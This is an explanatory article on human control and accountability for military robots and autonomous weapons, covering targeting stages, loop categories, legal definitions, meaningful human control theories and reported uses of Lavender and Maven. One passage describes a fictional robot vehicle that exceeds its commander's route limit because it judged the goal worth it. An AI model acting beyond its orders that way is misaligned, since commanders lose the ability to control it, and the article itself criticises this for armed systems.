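# Human control and accountability for military robots and autonomous weapons

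## How a robotic weapon is directed, and by whom

Military robots are machines that sense their surroundings and act in them for an armed force. Many are unarmed and do jobs such as clearing mines or hauling supplies. The armed ones range from drones that a pilot flies by radio or satellite link to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An engagement is one attack by a weapon on one target.

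Autonomous weapons predate the current debate about them. The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), gives the US Navy's Phalanx as the best-known early example. This radar-guided gun, which shoots down missiles close to a ship, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. An autonomous weapon doesn't need AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, counts even landmines as autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly used these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians and almost always with a person supervising. The ICRC sees armed forces moving away from these practices as they buy loitering munitions (small aircraft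 that circle over an area until they find a target) and add AI to target selection.

Whether people still control robotic weapons, and who should be held accountable when one kills wrongly, depends on which decisions in an attack people make. An attack involves many decisions, most of them made well before anyone fires.

### The stages of an attack

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar on a truck that moves every few hours. A person or machine must find the truck, identify it, select it from among other possible targets, engage it and then assess the result. NATO spreads these steps over a long official procedure, the joint targeting cycle, which Sari describes as a series of filters. The outermost filter is applied by the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments decide together which kinds of target the military may consider. The commander, the officer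 who decides whether to use a weapon, where, and under what orders, sets the aims and priorities within those limits.

Finding the truck means picking it out of drone video, satellite pictures and other intelligence. There is far more of this than analysts can get through, so machines already go through much of it. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for instance, runs image-recognition software over video and satellite imagery to detect, classify and track objects and mark them for a human analyst.

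Identifying an object means establishing that it is an enemy radar and not, say, a lorry with a mast. Software can compare the object's shape or radio emissions with a stored profile. It can also check one source against another. Israel's Habsora system reportedly tests whether a suspect telephone number is at the address that intelligence gives for it. Sari thinks it is much harder to automate judging whether a piece of intelligence is credible.

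Selection takes longest. Officers review whether the truck is a lawful target and whether the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when troops may use force, allow a strike. They exclude objects on a no-strike list and rank the rest, reportedly with the help of software. The operator, who activates, steers or supervises a particular weapon, acts last. Under NATO doctrine, the operator must confirm just before attacking that the object ahead is the target the officers approved. If the truck appears unexpectedly and must be hit at once, people apply the same tests in shortened form and may know much less about what they are hitting.

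The next step is the engagement, in which either a person or a machine may release the weapon. Afterwards, someone checks whether the targeted radar still works and who else was hurt. Software can help with this step too. A Phalanx gun, for example, automatically checks whether it has destroyed the missile it fired at.

No system in use runs this whole sequence alone. According to Sari, autonomous weapons carry out the last part of it, in which they search an area, match what they detect against a profile that people supplied, and attack.

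People write that profile too, and Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that they may have to settle the types of target while they are still designing and developing the weapon. A designer who decides which signals count as "hostile radar" has made part of the choice of target, perhaps years before the war. Testers then check whether the weapon behaves as its designers intended. In the United States, they must test it in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and test it again if machine learning changes how it operates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Political leaders set the rules that designers and testers work under. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons,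 as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported.

### In, on and off the loop

Soldiers and lawyers describe a person's part in an engagement by reference to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, choosing and acting.

A person is in the loop if they must approve each engagement before it happens. With a remotely piloted drone, for example, the pilot watches the camera picture, and no missile leaves the aircraft until a person releases it. The drone may hold its height and find its way home by itself, but the ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous because it can navigate by itself. The classification depends on whether a person or the machine selects the target and applies the force.

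A person is on the loop if the weapon engages by itself while they watch and can stop it. The Phalanx, an automatic gun on ships, works this way. Once a sailor has switched it to automatic, it searches the sky, detects an incoming object, evaluates the threat, tracks it and fires without further input. The sailor has only until the missile arrives to notice if something is wrong and halt the gun.

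"Off the loop", which some writers call "out of the loop", means that nobody can guide or stop the weapon after release. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is launched by a crew towards an area they have marked out beforehand. It searches for radar signals, compares each one with a library of hostile signals, and attacks a match without human confirmation. If a munition of this kind has no radio link to its crew, they cannot intervene after launch. They chose the area and the category "hostile radar", but not the specific truck in the example above, and they may not have known it was there.

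The same machine can move between these categories. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages without the operator. Sometimes policy keeps a person in control of a machine that could act alone. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has advertised it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each strike, which puts that person in the loop. The article also describes drones that could shift the other way. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with small drones in June 2025, pilots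 picked the final targets on their screens, but the drones had enough AI on board to carry on if they lost the signal.

American planners expect more of this movement. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026) quotes passages that describe "human in the loop" as current practice and future AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, which would be a step from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

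### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Decision-support systems are harder to distinguish from autonomous weapons than remote-controlled weapons are, because they can have a large influence on who dies. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets but does not itself attack, such as Project Maven or Habsora. At least one person has to act on its output before any force is used. Blanchard and Bruun point out that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a soldier will attack the civilian unless something stops it, while the same mistake in a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. How much protection that person provides depends on how carefully they check.

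The most influential definition of an autonomous weapon comes from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version applies the term to any weapon system that, after someone has activated it, can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". The original 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted on its release, used the phrase "a human operator". Removing the word "human" changed little, since the directive defines an operator as a person.

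The directive contrasts this with "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A homing missile fired at one chosen ship is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. But it can be unclear what counts as a selected group. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether a person has still selected the targets if the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one. The answer matters a good deal because the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists.

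A second definition comes from a group of government experts that works in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Paragraph 25 of the report the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 defines a "lethal autonomous weapon system" as a combination of at least one weapon with technological components, all "operating together". The combination must be "capable" of identifying a target, selecting it and then engaging it, with loss of life as the result, while nobody who operates the system intervenes. The ICRC, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), called the draft of this paragraph the foundation for all the provisions that follow it. Those provisions are not yet binding. The treaty's review conference in November gave the experts two more years and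 left open whether the outcome will be legally binding, as Anews reported that month.

The two definitions overlap heavily, and both depend on what a weapon can do. The Geneva text is narrower in one respect because it requires loss of life, so a gun that only shot down unmanned missiles would fit the American definition but arguably not the Geneva one. The Geneva text also lists identifying as a separate function. It is much wider in another respect because it refers to a combination, while the American definition refers to a weapon system, which suggests a single machine with its launcher and controls.

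For example, a radar on a hill, a drone overhead, a computer in a command post and a missile launcher in a wood may be unable to find, choose and destroy a truck individually. They can do it together if software passes data from one to the next and sends the launcher its order, with no person in between. A definition based only on what each machine can do by itself would miss this capability, which belongs to the network.

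In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari argues that the wording may now cover too much. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which covered only the parts a weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery was excluded because the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" is looser. Different sensors in a network may spot the target on different days, so it isn't always possible to tell in advance which machines make up the weapon. And if being "capable" of contributing is enough, states might have to put ordinary sensors through the legal review required for new weapons. The group's chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this, and the plain wording seems to justify that doubt.

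It is still worth looking at the whole network, because an officer who controls the launcher has rather little control if other machines have already found and chosen the target. An error in one component can also set off a domino effect in others, as Conn and colleagues (2025) warn.

### The duties in law, and who answers for them

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. Three of its duties matter most here.

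Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. They also may not attack soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A military radar is a military objective by its nature and will still be one in an hour. The ICRC contrasts this with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying ordinary passengers. A machine that searches for the shape of a bus cannot detect that change in use.

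Proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. If the radar truck is parked beside a hospital, it remains a lawful target, but striking it there may be a crime. Somebody has to weigh the expected harm to patients against the military value of destroying the radar, because no formula can settle the question.

Those who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and they must take feasible measures to spare civilians, such as choosing a different weapon or attacking at a different time.

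These rules are familiar, but they are hard to apply when the person launching a weapon does not know what it will hit. The ICRC holds that the user must judge, when activating the weapon, whether every strike it could make would be lawful, for the whole area and time it is active. Sari disagrees, arguing that the duty to verify applies to the actual object under attack, which nobody has identified at launch, so the user cannot have finished verifying it. The user can also hardly judge whether the harm from a strike would be proportionate before knowing that the object is a target. Under the ICRC's view, the law permits only weapons whose possible targets people can foresee in some detail. Sari's view requires some of the checking to happen after launch, and the weapon must do it if no person has a link to it.

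When the checking fails and the wrong people die, it helps to distinguish moral responsibility from accountability. A person is morally responsible for a death if it is fair to blame them for it, given what they knew and what they could have done. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to others, such as a court, a superior or a parliament, and bear sanctions for it. An operator who fires carelessly in an army that never investigates is morally responsible for any resulting deaths but faces no accountability. If a minister resigns over an accident that nobody could have foreseen, they have been held accountable even though they were not to blame.

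Suppose the munition sent after the radar truck homes in on an airport's civilian radar instead and kills people. An inquiry could require the designer who compiled the library of signals, the tester who passed it, the commander who drew the search area and the operator who launched the munition to explain what they did. It could still find that none of them had acted badly enough to deserve the blame for the deaths.

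## What makes human control meaningful

A person can be in the loop and still control almost nothing. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) imagine someone alone in a room who must press a button to fire a weapon every time a light bulb comes on. The weapon can't fire without this person, but they don't know what it will hit or why, and they have no grounds for refusing. They lack what is usually called meaningful human control, which means having enough knowledge, time and power to act for their control to be more than a formality.

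A person can rely on machines and still have meaningful control over a weapon. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range knows the target only through sensors and computers, and another computer steers the missile. Horowitz and Scharre think the pilot is still in control, because the pilot weighs those readings against what they know of the missile, the likely targets and the wider situation, and can decide not to fire.

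Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person can also have real power over some steps in an attack but none over the steps that matter more morally. The operator in the earlier example, whose munition hit an airport's civilian radar, could have called off the launch, but the mistake was in a library of signals that the operator may never have seen.

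### From a campaign phrase to a list of conditions

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article requiring states to review new weapons. The group introduced it in a 2013 paper on British policy, which called for such control over each attack. Horowitz and Scharre list three requirements from that paper. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects and the reason for proposing the object as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

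At an early UN meeting, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*. In May 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts who campaign on the issue, proposed a stricter standard, under which a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

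Horowitz and Scharre objected that hardly anyone in the history of war has had that much control. Since at least the catapult, soldiers have fired at places they couldn't fully see, with projectiles they couldn't call back. Horowitz and Scharre looked at how armed forces use weapons now, including the defensive guns and missiles that at least 30 countries let fire under supervision without someone pressing a button for each target. From these cases they drew three components: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have made effective control possible.

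Heather Roff of Oxford University and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) as a briefing for diplomats at the Geneva talks. They paid more attention to time than the others did. In their view, a person has to act while the information behind the decision is still relevant, though if the weapon works faster than people can, some other system or process may intervene instead. They also insisted on control at the tactical level, close to the fighting, so a general's order to begin a campaign would not count as control over the attacks within it. A weapon would need a new human order before moving from one attack to the next.

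| | Article 36, 2013 | ICRAC, 2014 | Horowitz and Scharre | Roff and Moyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the weapon | Its immediate and longer-term effects | Its likely and possible accidental effects | Enough to judge lawfulness, backed by testing and training | A predictable, reliable and transparent weapon that the user understands |
| Knowledge of the situation | Adequate information on the area and the proposed target | Full awareness, including changes since planning | Enough to judge lawfulness | Accurate information on the aim and the setting |
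| Time | No separate condition | Enough to deliberate | No separate condition | Action while the information is still relevant |
| Power to intervene | A person starts the attack | A person can quickly suspend or abort it | Effective control, but no need for recall after launch | Potential for timely intervention by a person, system or process |
| Answerability | For those who assess and execute | No separate condition | Follows from informed decisions | For individuals and for the organisations behind them |

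All four lists require a person who knows something about the weapon and the target and acts on that knowledge, so they have more in common than the disputes over the phrase suggest. They differ mainly on whether that person must be able to intervene after launch. Horowitz and Scharre seem to be right that requiring an abort switch on every weapon would outlaw the bow and arrow. But their own standard, "enough information to ensure lawfulness", does not settle the hardest cases, because the ICRC and Sari disagree over how much a user must verify before launch.

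### Tracking and tracing

None of these lists explains why its items amount to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to explain this with ideas from an older debate about free will.

In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people can be responsible for their actions, even if those actions have causes, so long as they have "guidance control". This places two conditions on the "mechanism" behind an action, which is roughly the process by which the person comes to act. First, the mechanism must respond to reasons, meaning that it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently, and to act on it, in a fairly wide range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may see the reason to go outside and help a person lying injured in the street, yet be unable to act on it. Second,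 the mechanism must be the person's own, which excludes processes such as brainwashing. People make a mechanism their own by seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices, including any they make by tossing a coin.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism so that, when a soldier acts through a machine, it includes the machine, its software and its screens as well as the soldier. Each half of guidance control then becomes a condition that this larger system must meet.

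They call the first condition tracking: the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To make this precise they use Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Let P be the statement that children are present at the target, and let M be whatever method the soldier uses to find out. M tracks P if

- when P is true, M would report that children are present, and
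- when P is false, M would not report it.

These statements cover situations that have not arisen, so a system can have a good record without satisfying them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did very well on its pictures, but it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

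This condition requires the system both to track the facts and to do what people have reason to want in light of them. Suppose a commander would call off a strike if there were children at the target. The system fails if its software misses the children, or if the software detects them but the attack goes ahead because nothing connects the detection to the decision.

The relevant reasons can belong to designers, commanders or lawmakers rather than the operator. They can also be bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon may be under meaningful human control and still serve a wicked purpose. The condition also does not settle whose reasons are relevant, which is a moral question that people have to answer separately.

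The second condition, tracing, develops the idea of ownership. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. Tracing responsibility is more complicated with machines because many people contribute. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an airline pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let the pilot do what they ought to do in an emergency. A pilot who neglects this may be to blame for a later collision, even if they could no longer prevent it. If the pilot did check but the designers had misunderstood their own system, responsibility may trace back to them.

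Tracing therefore requires someone in the chain to have a proper moral understanding of what the system does. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo 2026), a study of drone swarms in disaster response, specifies that at least one responsible person or institution must understand, or be in a position to understand, the system's capabilities, its possible effects and their own part in producing them. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp 2022) describes the purpose of both conditions as avoiding responsibility gaps, in which nobody is responsible for what a machine has done.

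The theory explains the requirements in the earlier lists. People need to know the situation and be able to intervene so that the system tracks their reasons, and they need to understand the weapon so that somebody can be held responsible for the result. The theory is less helpful to an engineer who wants to know how much of each is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a probabilistic system can be under meaningful human control if it is reliable enough for its purpose, but they leave others to decide how reliable that is.

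### Four test cases

An operator who approves every target a program proposes without examining any of them fails every list in the table for lack of knowledge. Longo, drawing on other researchers, says effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. This operator has perhaps only the first.

The result is less clear under the tracking and tracing tests. If the program were excellent, and its designers understood it and had built in the right reasons, the whole system might pass both tests despite the operator. The designers would then have control, and the operator's approval would add nothing. If the program is merely good, nobody catches its mistakes. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, defends autonomous weapons against most charges of lost control, but he agrees that operators who simply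 defer to a machine have stopped making meaningful moral choices, even if they release every weapon themselves.

An anti-tank mine is the reverse case. The soldier who buries it understands it thoroughly, so tracing is easy, but the mine responds only to a crude signal such as weight. A heavy enough harvester would set it off, even after the war had ended. The mine also fails Roff and Moyes's condition on time, because the soldier knew who was using the road that week but not who would be using it two years later. Wood regards anti-tank mines as acceptable when soldiers take proper precautions. He may be right, but then the precautions provide most of the control. Fences and warning signs keep farmers away, and a map lets engineers remove the mine once it is no longer needed.

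A homing missile fired at one chosen warship can't be recalled either, so it fails ICRAC's test. It passes Horowitz and Scharre's, because a trained crew knows how it will behave and where it shouldn't be used. If a ferry crossed its path, the missile might not respond to the crew's wish to spare the passengers, so tracking is imperfect. But the crew chose the ship, and little is likely to change in the few minutes before impact. If the missile instead searched a whole coastline for hours, it would start to resemble the mine. More generally, Roff and Moyes argue that a commander can predict less as the weapon becomes less predictable, the surroundings more complex, the area wider and the time longer.

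Wood's own test case is a thermostat. He sets the one in his office to 72°F (about 22°C), and it runs the heating and cooling as he intended. Then a colleague visits who has a medical condition and will fall ill if the room is too cold. Wood now has a moral reason to turn the heat up, but the thermostat can't respond to it. In a second version, the thermostat uses machine learning to estimate how warm he feels, and it cools the room on the day of the visit because he is wearing a thick sweater. Wood argues that the thermostat would still be under his meaningful control even if he could only change the setting early in the morning, and that the failure is his because he forgot his colleague. If that is right, a machine can be under meaningful control without tracking its user's moral reasons.

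The example does less damage to the tracking condition than Wood supposes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to the whole system of people and machines, which here includes a man who could have thought of his guest in the morning and chosen another setting. That system responds to reasons roughly as a forgetful person does. The example does more damage to the conclusion they draw from the condition. According to Wood, they hold that autonomous weapons fail because the weapons cannot track the reasoning that international law requires. He replies that the law has never required a weapon to reason and places that duty on the people who use it. Since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to the whole system, they should have asked whether the people and the weapon together can respond to reasons.

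People also disagree about what "control" means. Wood says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air is in control of the gun and is using it with criminal negligence. Control in this sense determines who is to blame. Campaigners want control that stops the wrong people from being shot, which the reckless gunman doesn't have. A requirement of meaningful human control is of little use to civilians unless it includes this second sense.

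### More control for some weapons than for others

The mine and the missile suggest that no single amount of control suits every weapon. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) bases its proposal on this idea. It compares Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, with a newer version of the Harpy that can circle for up to nine hours looking for radars. Both are autonomous weapons, but only the Harpy is likely to encounter civilians who weren't there at launch.

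Under one proposal, the form of human control could vary as long as people always keep three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", a person helps prevent the weapon's errors from becoming unlawful attacks. As an "accountability attractor", a person can answer for what happens. As a "moral agency enactor", a person, rather than a machine, makes the decisions that affect human life and dignity. These roles correspond to three common objections to autonomous weapons: that they will break the laws of war, that nobody will be responsible, and that they violate human dignity.

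Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a high level of human control over selecting and engaging targets as the default, because nobody can fully predict how these weapons will behave. States could agree by consensus on exceptions for particular weapons in particular uses, such as a missile shield, if they were satisfied that less control would still preserve the three roles. This avoids the catapult problem without letting each army decide what is adequate. But it requires governments to reach consensus on each exception, and they have found it hard to agree even on general terms.

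### Judgment, mindfulness and command

The United States has long agreed that the human role should vary, but it rejects the term "control" for that role. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". At the Geneva talks in March 2026, the American delegation rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

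The Americans argue against a fixed standard of human control. They say that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution already demand human judgment. They add that a fixed standard might restrict armies whose enemies ignore it, and could not suit both a ship's defences against drones and a munition loitering over a city. They also fear that arguments about technical control distract from commanders' responsibility.

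The choice between "judgment" and "control" matters because a commander can judge carefully before launch but have no power over the weapon afterwards. Commanders using long-range autonomous weapons can therefore meet a duty of judgment more easily than a duty of control. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require states to agree on exceptions, whereas the American standard leaves each government to decide what is "appropriate". The Lieber Institute's article warns that without minimum procedures for review, this standard may become "more formal than substantive". The Geneva group has tried to reconcile the two approaches with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

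Three recent proposals come from writers who think the original phrase draws attention to the wrong thing. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* objects to treating control as one person's decision at one moment. Designers exercise judgment when they choose training data and lay out the operator's screen, commanders do so when they limit the area and duration of a mission, and operators do so when they guide, watch and stop the weapon. Operators have, in some ways, the least control of the three. This is a better description of how attacks work than the button and the light bulb. The risk is that an army could point to many small judgments by many people and be unable to name anyone who judged the attack as a whole.

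In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) would replace "meaningful" with "mindful". He thinks "meaningful" is too vague and passive, because an army could satisfy it with a checklist and a kill switch that no one ever touches. Mindful users are alert and undistracted, and they notice when they are tired, biased or short of information. An interface can encourage this, for instance by blocking approval until the user has checked other sources for civilians near the target. Investigators could also ask afterwards whether the user had paid attention. The standard suits deliberate strikes much better than missile defence, where crews have only seconds to act, because Holland Michel says a mindful act can't be rushed.

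In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue for less direct human supervision. They think control conflicts with autonomy, because an army loses the benefit of a machine that can act alone if someone has to watch over it. Enemy jamming may also cut the communications link that supervision depends on. They prefer mission command, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to work out how.

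They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to report any change of route that would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour and the vehicle loses its radio link, but it takes the detour anyway because the aim is to save the soldier. The commander later approves. That seems sensible for an ambulance. If the vehicle were armed and the limit concerned whom it could attack, the same behaviour would mean exceeding its orders because it had calculated that its commander would approve. The case against control also relies on a narrow definition of control as direct human oversight of the system's actions and the ability to intervene. Roff and Moyes don't require that much, since they let other systems intervene where people are too slow.

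### Vague, or a ban in disguise?

Critics object that the phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague to forbid anything, and also that it is a disguised ban on all autonomous weapons. These two complaints seem incompatible.

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a definition the phrase would only shift the argument to what "meaningful" means. Roff and Moyes reply that the word marks a gap for states to fill by negotiating what sort of control they require. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) likewise recommends the term to structure discussion. Amoroso and Tamburrini even see "constructive ambiguity" as an advantage, since governments that disagree can start from the same words. That defence is weaker now, after another decade of talks, than it was in 2016. Still, the overlap between the four lists shows that the phrase has acquired a good deal of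 content, and the person with the button would not meet the requirements on any of them.

Wood makes the second complaint, that a rule requiring people to directly control each attack seems to exclude autonomous weapons by definition. It would also cover anti-missile systems that few people object to, and even a missile that scatters several warheads. Some campaigners openly want a ban. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that act without meaningful human control, and Wood quotes its conclusion that only a ban can guarantee that control. Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2016) calls for Britain to support both control over every individual attack and negotiations towards a prohibition.

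Whether the requirement amounts to a ban depends on what counts as one attack, so "attack" is the word that governments most need to define. Roff and Moyes accept that in law a single attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and that its limits in space and time are unsettled. A crew that switches on a Phalanx gun during a missile raid could then be controlling one attack, although the gun engages six missiles. Nine hours of hunting for radars across a region is much harder to describe as one attack. If every strike is a separate attack, Wood is right and the rule bans nearly everything that this debate is about, but if an attack can be as long and wide as a commander likes, the rule bans almost nothing, which is the outcome Roff and Moyes fear.

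## Approving each attack

Requiring a person to approve every engagement mostly settles the dispute over how much one attack can include, because each strike gets its own decision. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that people always make the final decision to engage a target in Iran, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. But an army can follow this rule and still have very little control if reviewers approve proposed targets without examining them. Much depends on what reviewers can see and how long they have to look at it.

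### What the reviewer sees

American forces now use the output of Project Maven through the Maven Smart System, a platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The system drew on 179 sources of data in 2024 and has added more since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, compared it to Google Earth in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. White dots mark objects on a map, with data on what each one is and whether it is friendly or hostile. In live video, the software draws a yellow box around each possible target it finds. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a target, compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in one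 program.

By the time a reviewer looks, the software has picked the object out of the video, labelled it and ranked the weapons available to hit it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports senior American officials as saying that in Iran it also helped to identify the top-priority targets. The reviewer can correct a label, and CSIS describes doing so as quick and straightforward, but a label may leave out what matters most. Manson describes an early version in which Microsoft, finding finer distinctions too hard, sorted everything into "people" and "vehicles". A reviewer who relied on the label "person" would not know whether it meant a soldier or a child. The algorithms have since improved.

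A reviewer can refuse a proposed target, but can't choose one that the software has left out. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap". The software filters out the alternatives and presents a single "best" target, so the commander has little left to judge. In ordinary automation bias, by contrast, the commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommends it. Even when people see a full list, its order can influence them. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a test with fingerprint examiners, whose software returns a ranked list of possible matches. When researchers shuffled the list, the examiners still spent longer on whichever print appeared to rank highest.

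A reviewer who keeps refusing to approve attacks also slows down a process that superiors judge by its output. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

If an army records only who approved a target and when, nobody can later tell whether the reviewer considered it carefully or approved it without thinking. A useful record would also include which images the reviewer opened, how long they looked, what confidence the software displayed and how often that reviewer rejects targets. Someone would then have to compare the record with what the strike hit. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather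 than in whether a person or a machine decides. He added that armed forces don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known account of operators approving attacks as a formality concerns Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system that searches data on people in Gaza for suspected militants. The account comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. A research paper quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) repeats the main figures: Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the first weeks of the war, and operators approved many of them in as little as 20 seconds. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* adds, without giving a source, that 10% of Lavender's identifications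 were wrong. That figure also comes from the officers Abraham interviewed, who said the army had checked a sample by hand.

If both numbers are right, Lavender marked about 3,700 people who were not militants even by the army's own standard. The officers also said that before a strike they often checked only that the target was a man. This check could catch a case in which a woman was using a militant's phone, but it could not distinguish a militant from a male neighbour or relative, so it would have missed most of the errors.

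The Israeli army denied this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Some outside researchers also doubt the 20-second figure. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) call the reports of decisions in seconds "likely incorrect" in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment*, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

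Nobody outside the army can settle this, because one side relies on unnamed officers and the other on the army they accuse. But Kahn and colleagues' version is not much more reassuring, since a commander who accepts a threshold at which one identification in ten is wrong has accepted those errors before any reviewer sees a name. The reviewer can reject individual names but can't change the threshold.

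### Maven in Iran

The scale of the American campaign in Iran is better documented than how targets were checked. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer. Cooper said that AI had helped to cut work that once took hours or days to seconds. He was describing how fast staff can process information, so this does not mean that each target got only seconds of human attention.

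In a clip that Democracy Now! broadcast, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the work for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done it for twice as many in two weeks. Taken literally, this means that someone working twelve hours a day for 14 days without a break would have had about five minutes for each target, including all the planning. Sankar was promoting his company's product and may have been exaggerating, but the claim shows what he considers a success.

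Feldstein told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence, but he gave no figure, and the number of reviewers is not public. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The one published measure of accuracy is from 2024, when Tech Brew reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in US military tests, compared with about 84% for human analysts. The tests measured whether the software could tell a truck from a tree, not how many strikes in Iran were mistakes, and the software has probably improved since.

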